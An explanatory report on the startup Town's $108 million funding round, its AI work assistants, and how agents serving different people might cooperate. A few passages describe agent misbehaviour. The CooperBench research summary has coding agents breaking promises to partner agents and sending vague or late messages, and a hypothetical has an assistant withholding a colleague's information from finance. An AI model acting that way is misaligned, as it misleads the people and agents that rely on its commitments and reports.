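# Town's $108 million funding round and its collaborating AI assistants

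## What is Town, and how did it raise $108 million?

Town is a San Francisco startup that sells AI assistants for work. On 19 October 2026 it announced that it had raised $108 million from investors in a deal that valued the company at $1 billion. Two venture capital firms, Forerunner Ventures and Menlo Ventures, led the deal. Such firms buy shares in young companies, most of which will fail, in the hope that a few become very large. Dina (2026), in *Town raises $108M at $1B valuation for AI assistants that team up*, also lists Andreessen Horowitz and First Round Capital, which already owned shares in Town, and five other firms: Better Tomorrow Ventures, Precedent.vc, Scribble Ventures, Serena Ventures and Sparked Ventures. Seven individuals, known as angel investors, also put in their own money.

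Each user gets one assistant, which Town calls a Townie. It connects to that person's email, calendar and documents, and it can draft a reply in their style, move a meeting or prepare a briefing for one. Town announced alongside the funding that different people's Townies can now send one another questions and hand off work. A team can also define a process once for every member's Townie to follow.

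A Townie is an AI agent: a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) connected to tools that let it take actions as well as write answers. A plain chatbot can write an email for someone to copy and send, while an agent with access to the person's account can send it itself. How good that email is depends a great deal on context, meaning what the assistant knows about the person and their work. Rampell and Moore (2026), in *Investing in Town*, give examples such as how someone writes to their team as opposed to a customer, which appointments matter, and which follow-ups the person tends to drop. People rarely write such things down, so an assistant has to learn them from a long record of what its user has done. Rampell and Moore call this accumulated context "the product" and argue that a competitor could not build it overnight. They work for Andreessen Horowitz and wrote this to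 announce the firm's investment in Town, so it explains what the investors were betting on and is not an independent assessment.

Town and Towns, a blockchain-based messaging company, are separate companies. They are easy to confuse because Andreessen Horowitz backed both. *Towns raised $25.5 million from Andreessen Horowitz* (McGrath, 2024) covers Towns.

### The founders

Jean-Denis Greze and Tony Vincent founded Town in late 2024, according to *Town's AI assistants learn your life* (Lazarus, 2026). Greze, the chief executive, had spent seven years as chief technology officer of Plaid, whose software connects people's bank accounts to other apps. Town's careers page credits him with leading engineering, product and design there while annual recurring revenue (current subscription revenue as a yearly rate) grew from $10 million to more than $300 million. During his time at Plaid, Visa tried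 to buy the company, but the deal collapsed under scrutiny from the US Department of Justice. Greze told Lazarus he learned from this that the only durable thing is to build something people love.

Vincent, the chief product officer, was director of applied AI product at Google. Before that, Vincent founded two startups: Aspen, which Google bought, and Sold, which Dropbox bought. Both founders have worked at Dropbox, where Greze led engineers and Vincent ran design.

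Plaid is probably the most relevant item in this list. Its business depended on data that banks held, which it could access with customers' permission but with little control over what the banks did. Town similarly depends on Google and Microsoft, which run the email and calendars that a Townie reads and also sell their own assistants. Someone who has built a large company on other companies' data has at least dealt with this problem before. Early investors pay close attention to founders' records in any case, because a company less than two years old has few results to examine.

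### The funding rounds

Startups usually sell shares to investors in batches called rounds. A seed round comes first and typically pays for building a product and finding its first users. The Series A is the first large round after the seed, and the Series B follows it. By convention, a company raises a Series A once it has a product people want and a Series B once it is ready to sell that product on a larger scale, but the letters only mark the order of the rounds, and no rule sets their size. In each round, one or two lead investors negotiate the price and terms with the company. They usually invest the most, and one of their partners often joins the board. Other investors then buy in on the same terms.

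Town has raised three rounds of funding. The seed figures below come from *Town*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies, and the Series A figures come from a press release by Town (2026).

| Round | Announced | Amount | Lead | Other firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Before June 2026 | $18 million | First Round Capital | Alt Capital, Conviction |
| Series A | 3 June 2026 | $55 million | Andreessen Horowitz | Forerunner, First Round, Alt Capital, Conviction |
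| Series B | 19 October 2026 | $108 million | Forerunner, Menlo | Andreessen Horowitz, First Round and five others |
| Total | | $181 million | | |

Readers may also see a total of "at least $160 million", which appears to omit the seed round, since the Series A and Series B alone add up to $163 million.

Alt Capital and Conviction invested in both earlier rounds, but Dina does not list them among the Series B investors. They may still have taken part, since announcements often leave out smaller investors.

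The Series A coincided with Town's public launch. The Series B followed four and a half months later, was almost twice as large, and accounts for about 60% of all the money Town has raised. Town was already planning the team features by June, when its press release listed three priorities for the Series A money: making Townies more capable, giving users more control over what Townies do, and extending the assistant "from individuals to groups".

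The way people described the company did change over the summer. In June the investors talked about Town as a consumer product. Alex Rampell, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who sits on Town's board, discussed in the press release what protects "consumer applications" from competition, and he and Moore expected personal assistants to become one of the decade's defining kinds of consumer software. By October the pitch was about whole teams at work. Lazarus reported in June that work already made up some 70-80% of usage, so the change was smaller than it sounds. But investors valued Town at $1 billion when it had only begun to extend its product from single users to groups.

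Part of the investors' enthusiasm seems to have come from using these assistants themselves. Renbarger and Newcomer (2026), in *Amid Personal Assistant Investor Frenzy, Town Nears $1 Billion Valuation*, remarked that venture capitalists looked like the "power users" of Town and of a rival, Instinct. Rampell and Moore, writing as investors, say they began to pay attention when people who loved Town were sharing it in their own circles and group chats. This is decent evidence that some very busy people like the product, but weaker evidence about everybody else. Venture capitalists spend an unusually large share of their day on the email, introductions and meetings that a Townie handles, and they are quicker than most people to try new software.

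### The change of lead investor

Index Ventures first seemed likely to lead the Series B, but it did not. On 27 August, Renbarger and Newcomer reported in the technology newsletter Newcomer, citing unnamed sources, that Town was in talks to raise money at a $1 billion valuation with Index as the lead. Index was also backing Instinct, which makes a personal assistant that people call or text. Sacra's *Instinct* lists Index and the venture firm Benchmark as co-leads of Instinct's $250 million round that August. A month later, Instinct raised another $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation (Dotson, 2026, *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*).

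On 3 September Renbarger and Newcomer updated their story. A source had confirmed that Forerunner and Menlo were replacing Index, after Instinct "appeared upset" that Index planned to invest in both companies. They credited the news to another journalist, Alex Konrad, and quoted Konrad's defence of their first report. According to Konrad's sources, Newcomer had not got the story wrong, and what followed was "an about-face that is unusual for such a buzzy round".

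Town confirmed in its October announcement that Forerunner and Menlo led the round, and Dina does not name Index among the investors. The claim that Index had been about to lead comes from unnamed people, but two sets of journalists reported hearing it, which lends it some support even if their sources may overlap. The evidence for why the lead changed is much weaker. The explanation comes from anonymous sources and is hedged with the word "appeared", and Renbarger and Newcomer quote nobody from Index, Instinct or Town in the update. Instinct may have objected and Index given way, but Town may instead have preferred other investors once the conflict became plain, or the terms may have changed for an unrelated reason. The public reporting does not show which of these happened.

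Such a conflict would matter to a startup because a lead investor generally sees the company's finances and hears its plans, and a partner with a board seat takes part in its main decisions. A founder might reasonably worry that a rival could learn about the company through a shared investor, or that the investor would favour the rival if it had to choose. Many venture firms therefore avoid funding direct competitors, though firms do depart from this custom. One investor reminded Renbarger and Newcomer that Greylock, another venture firm, once held shares in both Facebook and LinkedIn.

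That precedent helps Index only if Town and Instinct are as different as Facebook and LinkedIn turned out to be. Renbarger and Newcomer describe Town as an assistant for companies and Instinct as one for consumers, and they call Instinct a "potential" rival. Sacra lists Town as a direct competitor of Instinct, since both read a user's email and calendar and act on what they find. Index could have backed both without much trouble if the first description is right, but either company had grounds to object if Sacra's is. Town's history does not settle the matter, because its investors were calling it a consumer product only three months earlier.

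Losing Index does not seem to have lowered Town's valuation, since the $1 billion it announced in October was the same figure Renbarger and Newcomer had reported in August. But the new leads affect how much an outsider can infer from that price. Forerunner had been an investor since the Series A, so it knew the company well, and its willingness to put in more money is a good sign. However, an existing investor also benefits from a high price in a new round, because the shares it already owns rise in value on paper. Menlo does not appear among the investors in either earlier round, so its agreement is better evidence that an investor without a prior stake thought the price was fair.

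### What share of the company $108 million bought

Town's $1 billion valuation is the price of one share in its latest round multiplied by the total number of shares, including those not sold in the round, so it is not an amount that anyone paid for the company. A post-money valuation includes the shares that new investors just bought and the cash they put in, while a pre-money valuation excludes both.

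Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the new shares cost $10 each. The investors then received 10.8 million shares for their $108 million. If $1 billion is the post-money figure, Town has 100 million shares after the round, and the investors' part is

108 / 1,000 = 10.8%.

The company without the new cash would then be worth $892 million. If $1 billion is the pre-money figure, there were already 100 million shares before the round and there are 110.8 million after it. The company with its new cash is worth $1.108 billion, and the investors' part is

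108 / 1,108 = about 9.7%.

Dina writes that the Series B "values" Town at $1 billion, which could mean before or after the new investment. Startups more often quote the post-money valuation, which is also the larger of the two, so the stake sold is more likely 10.8%, though this is an inference from common practice.

Either percentage is the combined stake bought by all the Series B investors, including Forerunner, Andreessen Horowitz and First Round, which already owned part of Town. Without a breakdown of the $108 million, the share bought by new investors such as Menlo can't be calculated. The three earlier backers' total holdings must be larger than what they bought in October.

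For those who owned shares before, the effect runs the other way. A person who held 20% of Town and bought nothing in the round would now hold about 17.8% on the post-money reading, or just over 18% on the pre-money one. (This assumes that Town issued new shares for the whole $108 million, and that it did not set aside extra shares for employees at the same time, as companies often do.)

The $1 billion valuation also probably overstates the value of the ordinary shares that founders and employees tend to hold. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back first if the company is sold for a low price. This makes preferred shares worth more, but the headline valuation applies their price to every share. The size of the difference for Town depends on terms that companies seldom publish. It is also impossible to say how much the price rose between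 June and October, because Town announced the Series A without giving a valuation.

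## How does a Townie learn one person's work and act on it?

The accumulated context that Town's investors are betting on starts with a user's email and calendar. Lazarus reported that users must connect both to sign up. Most chatbots require much less, and someone can use ChatGPT for months without connecting any account to it. Greze explained the requirement and much of the design behind it in Platformer's *Town's CEO on the self-organizing company*, an August 2026 interview with the technology journalist Casey Newton, who had been using Town for a couple of weeks. Greze reasoned that Town can build a different kind of product if it can assume that every assistant can read an inbox and change a calendar.

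### The first minute and the first week

A new user names the Townie, which comes with a cartoon character and its own email address. Town then samples some recent emails, searches the web for the person and produces a first profile in about 30 to 60 seconds. Newton remembered it taking about 90 seconds, and Greze guessed that it had worked better than usual because there is a lot about Newton online. Greze accepts that a quick profile will be less accurate, but he wants it early because this is when people first feel the product is different from others they have tried.

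In the first five minutes, the Townie also suggests three to five things it could do right away. Greze thinks most people need these suggestions because they have little idea what AI can do. His example is a real estate agent whose Townie offers to check for new properties in the local market every morning. The agent only has to press a button to accept.

Over the following week, Town builds a much fuller version in the background, which costs it much more. Town's help page *Profiles* lists details such as the user's job and company, the people they talk to most, the projects that keep coming up, and how they write, down to the sign-off. *Walking Alongside* (Greze and Vincent, 2026) adds habits such as the recap a user always sends after calls. Town also writes a short file on each person the user deals with. In the sample Greze gave Newton, the file records that the user has known Alice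 for seven years, mostly professionally, and once helped her get a job. It also lists what the two are working on now and notes that the user's emails to her open with "Hi".

A Townie learns mainly by having Town record facts about the user in a profile and give the language model the relevant ones for each job. This doesn't require retraining the model, and users can open the profile and correct it. They can also state a preference, such as no meetings before 10am, which Town stores permanently and applies wherever they use the Townie, including Slack and WhatsApp.

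### The wiki and live search

The profile is part of what Town calls the wiki, a set of 5 to 20 pages about the user. Greze credits the general idea to others, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and says Town hid the wiki from users for a long time before finding that people love reading about themselves. He compares it to a map. The pages are summaries that refer to particular emails and calendar events, and they are meant to leave out most private details. When the user asks for something, the Townie finds the references in the wiki and pulls the original messages into the session, roughly the working record of one conversation or task.

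Twenty pages can't cover years of correspondence, so Town also uses federated search, which sends a query to the search engines already built into Gmail, Google Calendar, Notion and other services. Town's *Assistant* also lists email attachments, Google Drive, Slack and Dropbox, for users who have connected them. Town runs these searches live and does not keep its own index of everything in the accounts.

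The alternative is to copy every message and file into one central index and search that. Greze says this would be very expensive. Town would have to process and store a huge number of emails that nobody will ever ask about. A live search also uses the account's current contents, while a central index would go out of date unless Town updated it constantly. An outdated index would lack an email that arrived a minute ago and might still contain a file the user deleted yesterday.

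The other difference is how much a thief could steal from Town. A central index would be a second copy of the user's correspondence, so without one there is much less to take. But Town still holds the wiki and the access tokens, which are digital keys to the connected accounts, and a thief with working tokens could read the originals. Town's *Trust & Security* says the tokens have an extra layer of encryption. It also says this is not "zero-knowledge" encryption, meaning Town's own systems can process a user's content while carrying out tasks.

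Federated search probably gives worse results in some cases, since Town is limited to what each service's search engine finds. Suppose a user asks about "the office lease" but the landlord's emails only mention "the Folsom Street unit". A search for matching words could miss them, whereas a good central index might match them by meaning. The wiki should help, because a page about the office move can refer directly to the landlord's emails. However, Town builds the wiki from a sample, so it will only help with things that were in the sample or came up later.

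### What Town keeps and what it deletes

Greze told Newton that Town deletes all sessions after 15 days, except for a special kind that it keeps indefinitely because the user may have asked the Townie to remember something. The wiki and the user's stated preferences also remain. So if a Townie reads an old contract today to answer a question, Town should no longer have that text in three weeks, but it will still have the user's preference for short replies.

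The 15-day deletion rule is difficult to confirm from what Town has published. Town's *Privacy Policy*, as of November 2026, does not mention it and says that Town will retain personal information for as long as someone has an account. That wording would allow deletion after 15 days but does not require it. The policy excludes data that Town handles for business customers, so the rule may appear in their contracts. Town's help pages also describe conversations that users can pin and return to later, which suggests that the exception for lasting sessions may be quite broad. Town makes a firmer commitment to people who delete their accounts. It says it permanently removes everything within 30 days, apart from narrow exceptions such as legal holds.

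Town's pages also conflict on whether it trains AI models on data from the apps users connect. According to the security page, it does so only if the user opts in, but according to the privacy policy, it may do so unless the user opts out. Both exclude Google data, which for many users will be most of what a Townie reads. Someone who connects Slack or Notion would be wise to check the setting.

### Which AI model does the work

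According to Dina, Town uses models from the major AI labs and picks one for each task. This makes sense because the tasks vary widely in difficulty. One Australian plumber told Town he gets 300 emails a day, and a small, cheap model can probably tell a supplier's bill from an emergency. A delicate reply to an angry customer may justify a better, more expensive model. Town can also switch when one lab overtakes another or has an outage.

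In practice, Town may rely on one provider more than this suggests. Town's *AI model providers*, dated May 2026, describes one primary provider for the assistant and its routines, with OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini used only when particular rules select them. Town may have spread the work more widely by October. Its contracts forbid these companies from training on customers' data, but each added provider also handles some users' email.

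### Routines

Much of a Townie's work happens without a fresh request. A routine is a repeatable task that a Townie runs on a schedule or when something happens. Town used to call these workflows, and Town's *How It Works*, from April 2026, divides each one into four parts:

- A trigger, such as a new email or a set time each morning. Users can also start a routine by hand.
- Instructions, which most users will write in plain language, though Town also accepts code.
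- The tools it may use, such as reading email, adding labels, creating calendar events or searching the web. A routine can't use a tool that the user has not enabled.
- A mode, which determines how much it can do without asking.

Users create routines by describing them. In an example from Town's *Building Routines*, a user asks for a routine that spots receipts and invoices, extracts the vendor and amount, and labels the emails. They then ask it to archive them. A test run finds two receipts from the previous day, and the user adds an exception to keep anything over $500 in the inbox. The exchange takes four short requests. The routine is live from the first request, so mistakes in early versions can affect real email.

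Town's *Modes*, from May 2026, sets out three modes:

| Mode | Reading and searching | Making changes, such as labelling or sending |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Immediately | Immediately |
| Approval required | Immediately | Only once the user approves |
| Read only | Immediately | Never, though it can still email reports to the user |

All three let a routine read without approval, so a user who wants to limit what a Townie looks at has to remove tools or disconnect accounts. Users can also set a different mode for a particular tool. Town's *Routines* gives the example of a payment tracker that logs invoices to a spreadsheet by itself but waits for approval before chasing anyone for payment.

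### A meeting briefing from start to finish

Town suggests routines that users can ask for, including one that looks up the people in a meeting whenever an invitation arrives and sends the user a briefing. Suppose a user has set this up and is invited to a call with Alice, from Greze's sample file, and her colleague Ben, whom the user has never met.

1. The invitation lands in the user's inbox and triggers the routine.
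2. The Townie reads the calendar event to get the time, the subject and the names.
3. It checks the wiki, which has a file on Alice but nothing on Ben.
4. It follows the references in Alice's file and searches the user's email and documents for anything recent. It finds a draft contract that she sent last week and a promise by the user to comment on it.
5. It searches the web for Ben and his employer.
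6. A language model turns all this into a short briefing that says who Ben is, where the contract stands and what the user still owes Alice.
7. The Townie saves the briefing as a document in Town and sends it to the user. It can also put a private copy in the calendar.

Sacra's *Town shifts to always-on agent operations* confirms that the routine reads the calendar, researches the participants, saves a document and optionally writes the calendar copy. The contract and the steps for finding it are an illustration of how the wiki and federated search would help.

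The mode makes little difference until the last step, because the earlier steps only involve reading and writing a summary. In read-only mode, the user would still receive the briefing but not the calendar copy. With approval required, the calendar copy would presumably wait for the user's approval. This makes briefings fairly safe to automate, though a routine that replies to Alice would be riskier.

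### Less asking by default

Town has changed how often a Townie asks for approval before acting. In June, both Town's press release and Vincent's launch post on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, promised "approval-required defaults". Town's May documentation advised users to start each new routine in approval-required mode and switch to autonomous mode only after test runs and a period of review.

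By late October the default was the opposite. Town now says that routines start on a setting called Auto and run without asking. Users who want to review actions visible to other people must switch to Human in the Loop. In a user's own conversations, the Townie does what the user explicitly asked for, but asks first when an action goes beyond the request or looks unsafe. Users can also list trusted contacts whom the Townie may email directly, although Greze told Newton in August that sending email to outsiders was not part of the core product. On one help page, Town still tells users that calendar changes need approval by default, although the same page gives automatic approval as the default for routine actions.

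This seems like a significant change, since many people never touch the default settings. There is a reasonable case for it, because people who face constant requests tend to stop reading them. Town itself warned in its May guidance that approval only works if users review what they approve. Town also has a commercial reason to ask users for approval less often. Sacra warned in June that fear of small errors might keep many users in approval-required mode, which would leave Town as a supervised drafting tool. But the June promise no longer describes the product, and a user who signed up because of it should check their settings.

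### What users do with it, and Newton's trial

Most of the published examples come from Town. In Vincent's post, a chief financial officer drafted 120 personalised emails to investors in an afternoon, and an accountant cut her busy-season hours from 80 to 60. A nonprofit director receives grant requests as photographs of handwritten notes in foreign languages, and his Townie translates, summarises and files them. The press release describes the owner of a small recruiting business who tracks all her candidates through Town, without specialised software. Greze says that about 30% of what his own Townie does is family logistics with his wife.

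Town chose these stories and does not name the people in them, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical. The accountant saves 25% of her hours, but Greze told Newton that AI probably touches only 10 or 20% of the toil in office work today, which suggests that she is unusual.

The example Town seems proudest of is a founder who observes Shabbat and once mentioned in passing that he was offline on Fridays. His Townie set up a Saturday-night briefing without being asked. One commenter on Vincent's post liked this but asked how Town decides whether to act on something it has learned or just store it. The question matters because a user can easily ignore an unwanted briefing, but an unrequested message or meeting would involve other people.

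Newton's account is more useful because he had no stake in selling the product. He was starting a company with the journalist Kevin Roose and had already built a workspace for it in Notion, but felt he had given himself "a giant new project to maintain". Within minutes of his signing up, Town identified that he was launching a company and needed studio space and a network deal. He thought the meeting briefings were "really good". But he described the assistant itself, which he called Town's core bet, as something that "at least for the moment, I could take or leave". He was excited instead by the wiki and the idea that a company's knowledge base could write itself.

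This is one person's experience over a couple of weeks, and assistants that improve with use might deserve a longer trial. Newton also pressed Greze on whether such tools make people more productive or only make them feel more productive. Greze said he did not know whether briefings save time or make people more effective in meetings, and pointed out that people pay for them.

Newton's reaction partly supports the investors, since he valued what Town knew about him more than what it did for him. But it gives less support to Rampell and Moore's claim that competitors can't build this context overnight. Newton's first thought on seeing the wiki was that everyone would copy it, and Town produces a rough version in about a minute and a full one in a week. Any rival with access to the same inbox could presumably do the same. The corrections and preferences a user adds over many months would be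 harder to reproduce, but someone who has used Town for two weeks hasn't had time to add many.

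## How do assistants that serve different people work together?

A Townie can only read what its user can read. A sales representative's Townie can find a customer's last email, but it can't tell whether the finance team would accept a lower price, so someone has to ask. The features Town announced alongside its Series B let Townies ask some of these questions themselves.

According to the company's description, reported by Dina, when Townies exchange questions or work, each shares only what its own person would share (a hard judgment even for people), asks permission when needed, and brings decisions back to that person.

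Much of the collaboration between assistants seems to happen in the app's threads, which are conversations about a particular piece of work. According to Town's *Web App*, when a user adds a teammate to a thread, the teammate's Townie joins too. A teammate who is not yet on Town gets an invitation. Town's *Trust & Security* says that threads with people the user trusts start on Auto, which lets a Townie carry out explicit requests without asking, while other group threads start on Balanced, in which only the user can ask their own Townie for help. This suggests that Townies can question each other freely only where their users trust each other.

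Townies can also email and text customers, partners and job candidates, who don't need Townies themselves. This is a large change from the summer, when Town kept email to outsiders out of its core product. Town still says that a Townie asks by default before sending "anything important". The list of trusted contacts is off until the user sets it up, and it can include everyone at a company's email domain.

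### Shared workflows

Town gives sales call preparation as an example of a process that a whole team shares. When the team updates the process, every sales representative's Townie picks up the change.

Suppose a sales manager wants each briefing to mention unpaid invoices, because someone recently pitched an upgrade to a customer who was disputing a bill. Ordinarily, the manager would email all 20 representatives, and some would forget. With a shared workflow, the manager edits the workflow's definition once, and all 20 briefings include unpaid invoices the next morning.

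Some of this existed before October. Town's guide *Teams* describes "installable routines", which each member runs on their own data, and "group routines", which run once for the whole team. Teams can also write "skills", such as guidance on how to reply to customers, and each Townie decides when to use them. Call preparation is closest to an installable routine, since every representative has different calls. According to the guide, each member gets a separate copy of an installable routine, but it doesn't explain what happens to the copies when the original changes. Automatic updating may therefore be the main thing Town added.

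By default, only a team's owners and admins can create installable routines and skills. This seems sensible, because a wrong price list in a shared workflow would also reach all 20 briefings by morning. Shared workflows are otherwise the easier half of the October announcement, since the Townies only have to follow the same instructions, without exchanging messages.

### A discount before a sales call

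In this hypothetical example, which does not come from Town, Maya sells software and has a 2pm call with a customer who wants 20% off a $50,000-a-year contract. She can give up to 10% herself, but anything more needs approval from Omar in finance. Maya and Omar each have a Townie, and both have allowed their Townies to exchange messages.

| Step | Message | What the sending Townie can see | Approval |
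|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maya's Townie tells her that the customer wants more than she can give, and offers to ask finance | Maya's email, calendar and sales records | Maya agrees |
| 2 | Maya's Townie asks Omar's for a price of $40,000 a year, and gives the customer's name and the 2pm deadline | As above | None, as Maya has just agreed |
| 3 | Omar's Townie asks how long the customer would commit for | Omar's email, finance's profit margins and Maya's request | None, if Omar allows routine questions |
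| 4 | Maya's Townie replies that the draft contract runs for two years | Maya's accounts and the question | None, if Maya lets it share contract terms with finance |
| 5 | Omar's Townie shows him the request, the contract length and the effect on profit | Omar's accounts and both of the other Townie's messages | Omar approves, on condition of a two-year contract |
| 6 | Omar's Townie sends back the approved price and the condition, but not the profit margin | As above | None, as Omar has just approved |
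| 7 | Maya's Townie adds the decision to her briefing and drafts a new quote | Maya's accounts and the decision | Maya, before the quote goes out |

The company needs Omar's approval in step 5 because he is responsible for the margin. Maya's approval in step 7 matters because an offer to a customer is awkward to withdraw.

The Townies remove the wait for the answer about contract length. If Maya and Omar were emailing each other, Omar might read her request between two meetings, ask about the length, and not see her reply until after the second meeting. With the Townies, he needs one free moment instead of two, but if he is busy until 2pm, Maya still goes into the call without an answer.

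Omar could also remove this wait by letting his Townie grant some discounts without him. WorkOS's *Jean-Denis Greze on why Town's agent can't send email* (2026), an August interview on the software company's blog, describes how users can loosen the rules. After a user has approved the same kind of action about ten times, Town offers to stop asking. It never makes the offer if the user edited half of the drafts or left them unsent. The user has to click to accept because, Greze said, "you don't want the AI to be able to change its own permissions".

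This works well for Greze's example of forwarding certain emails to the billing department, since bills are much alike. Discounts vary more, so ten approvals of 12% for small customers are weak evidence that Omar would approve 20% for a large one. He would probably want a firm limit on size too.

The example also gets harder if Maya has told a colleague that the customer would probably settle for 15%. Omar would want to know this, and the company would be better off if he did. But Maya may prefer an easy sale, and a Townie that shares only what she would share might leave it out. People already keep such things from the finance team, so Townies wouldn't necessarily make the problem worse, but they wouldn't solve it.

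### One agent for everyone, or many for one person

A company could avoid this exchange of messages by giving everyone one shared agent. Asana, which makes project-tracking software, sells shared agents called AI Teammates. According to Asana's *Understanding access control for AI Teammates*, a Teammate answers only from material that both it and the person asking can access.

Software can enforce Asana's rule exactly. But if Maya asked an agent that follows it about the discount, the agent could not use finance's margins in its answer, because Maya isn't allowed to see them. Omar's Townie can read the margins and pass on only the conclusion. This is probably the strongest reason to give each person a separate assistant, but sharing conclusions this way relies on a person or model correctly identifying which ones are safe to pass on.

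*Why multiplayer AI matters*, a lesson from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues for a shared space where agents and people work together. It compares AI that serves one person to a "super suit", which makes its wearer faster but easily leaves information stuck with them. In a shared space, people don't have to request information because everyone can already see it. This may be enough for a small team with few secrets, but it is less suitable for salaries, job applications or profit margins.

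Town offers both personal and shared assistants. In June, Greze and Vincent promised that a Townie works only for its user ("Just you"). But the earlier guide to teams describes a shared Slack assistant that anyone in the company's workspace can question, with access only to the integrations the team opens to it.

Townies also differ from the groups of agents that many AI products run for a single user. In such a group, a lead agent might split a research question among five others and then combine their findings. All six work for the same person, who can let them all see everything. They may make mistakes or duplicate work, but they don't have to keep secrets from each other or ask another person for permission.

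### What the assistants need in order to cooperate

Omar's Townie needs to check that a request really comes from Maya's Townie and that Maya is entitled to make it. Checking identity should be fairly easy inside Town, where both Townies belong to accounts on the same system. It is harder with outside email, which attackers can exploit.

The company's rules determine whether Maya can request a discount and whether Omar can grant it. Town's teams have owners, admins and members, but these roles govern matters such as who can invite people or publish routines, not who can approve a 20% discount. The company would presumably have to set that rule in the shared workflow or its sales software.

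The Townies also need permissions that limit what they can read and do in other software. Front, which makes software for handling customer messages, connects to Town through each employee's own sign-in. According to Front's *How to enable and use the Town integration*, a Townie can therefore see only the conversations its user can see, and the user must approve every action it prepares in Front.

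With Town's team integrations, one person signs in to a service such as Gong, which records sales calls, and the whole team shares that account's access. Town advises using a regular account instead of an admin's. But every member can manage integrations by default, so one careless sign-in could give the whole team's Townies more access than anyone intended.

Assistants need to agree on a format for their messages, or at least on what the messages must include. Townies can presumably write to each other in plain English, but "20% off" could mean 20% off the list price or 20% off what the customer pays now. A form with separate fields for the current price, the new price and the deadline would prevent this ambiguity. But it would be less flexible, because it would need a new field whenever the company thought of a new condition.

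Lastly, someone may need to prove later who agreed to what. Town gives users a history of their approvals and a log of actions for each run of a routine. But Greze has said that Town deletes most sessions after 15 days, and he told Platformer that Town's contracts forbid employers from reading employees' conversations with their Townies. If the customer disputes the price in six months, Omar's manager may find few records to check. Copying the approval into the company's own sales records would help.

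Two public standards cover parts of this. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI programs to tools and data. A company such as Front runs an MCP server, which sends the agent a list of available actions and the information each one requires. The agent chooses an action, and the server carries it out and returns the result. Town connects to Front this way and also lets users add their own MCP servers.

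Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could work together, and later passed it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software projects. An A2A agent publishes a "card" listing its abilities and how to sign in. Another agent can then send it a message, which may open a task whose status both can follow. Maya's request could have the status "input required" while finance's agent waited for the contract length, and "completed" once the price came back. The protocol would not determine whether Omar has authority to approve that price, or which of his reasons Maya may see.

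Town has not disclosed what message format Townies use with each other, whether they use A2A, how one Townie checks another user's authority, or whether the two users get a joint record of their agreement. Town may not need a public standard yet, because it runs the Townies on both sides and outsiders can use email and text. A standard would become more useful if customers began sending their own AI agents to ask for discounts.

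### How well do agents cooperate?

Town hasn't published any tests of Townies working together either, so the best evidence comes from experiments on other agents. The results are mostly discouraging, but the experiments differ in important ways from the case of Maya's discount.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines popular open-source systems in which several agents share a task, such as writing a program. Human experts read 150 records of the agents' conversations and identified 14 kinds of failure. The researchers then used a language model to label more than 1,600 records. Roughly a third of the failures they found arose between agents, for instance when one ignored another's message or went ahead without asking about something unclear. In one case, an agent had information that a login required a phone number as the username but didn't share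 it with the agent supplying the login details. That agent didn't ask, and the task failed.

The same thing could happen in an office. If Omar's Townie assumed a one-year contract instead of asking, Omar might refuse a discount he would otherwise have approved. But these agents all served one user, and many of the failures came from poor instructions or a lack of checking, which a company can fix without a better model.

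Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested more directly whether teams of agents beat a single one. They compared one agent with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of design, model and task, with comparable tools and computing budgets. On a financial analysis task that divides neatly into parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39-70% worse. Teams made little difference on Workbench, which simulates office tasks such as sending email and scheduling meetings, and the best kind did only about 6% better than a single agent.

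Maya's discount looks more like the planning task, since Omar can't decide until he has the contract length and Maya can't send a quote until he decides. Preparing for a call with material from sales, support and finance would be easier to divide among assistants. So Townies may be better at gathering information from several people than at handling decisions where each person has to wait for another.

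*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Town's situation because each agent has its own job. It contains more than 600 programming tasks in which two agents add different features to the same software. The agents work separately but can message each other, and they succeed only if both features work once the researchers combine the code. Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features alone.

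The agents spent up to a fifth of their effort talking to each other, which reduced direct clashes between their edits but didn't raise the success rate. Messages were often vague or late, agents broke promises about what they would change, and they misjudged what their partner was doing even after being told. Broken promises would be especially harmful in an office, where people make plans based on what a colleague's assistant has agreed to.

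Small mistakes also matter more in programming than in most office work. A single line can stop two features from combining, while Omar can understand a slightly clumsy request. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably score much higher. But Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to help less, or even to hurt, once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of a task. Better models may therefore reduce the benefit of splitting up work that one agent could do.

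Town splits the work for a different reason, which is that many companies would not allow one agent to see everything. The three experiments compare a team of agents with a single agent that has that access. The realistic alternative to Maya's and Omar's Townies is Maya and Omar emailing each other, and they also send vague messages and forget to reply. None of the experiments compares agents with people working this way, and none includes people who have to approve what the agents share. The experiments are good evidence that agents coordinate imperfectly, but they can't show whether Townies coordinate worse than the people they assist.

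### How errors add up over several handoffs

Even a small chance of error becomes significant over a long process. Suppose a task passes through five handoffs and each succeeds 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = about 77%.

So nearly one task in four goes wrong somewhere. Real failures are unlikely to be fully independent, since one confusing request might spoil every handoff in its task and leave other tasks unaffected. The share of tasks that succeed would range from 75% if failures never occurred together to 95% if they always did, so assuming independence gives a result near the low end.

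Human review improves these numbers a great deal. If a reviewer catches and corrects 80% of the errors at each handoff, the failure rate per handoff drops from 5% to 1%, and about 95% of tasks succeed. A single review at the end that catches 80% of faulty tasks would stop about as many mistakes, letting fewer than 5% of tasks through with an error, and would take one review per task instead of five. But about 18% of tasks would come back for repair, possibly from the beginning, and a customer may already have seen an earlier mistake.

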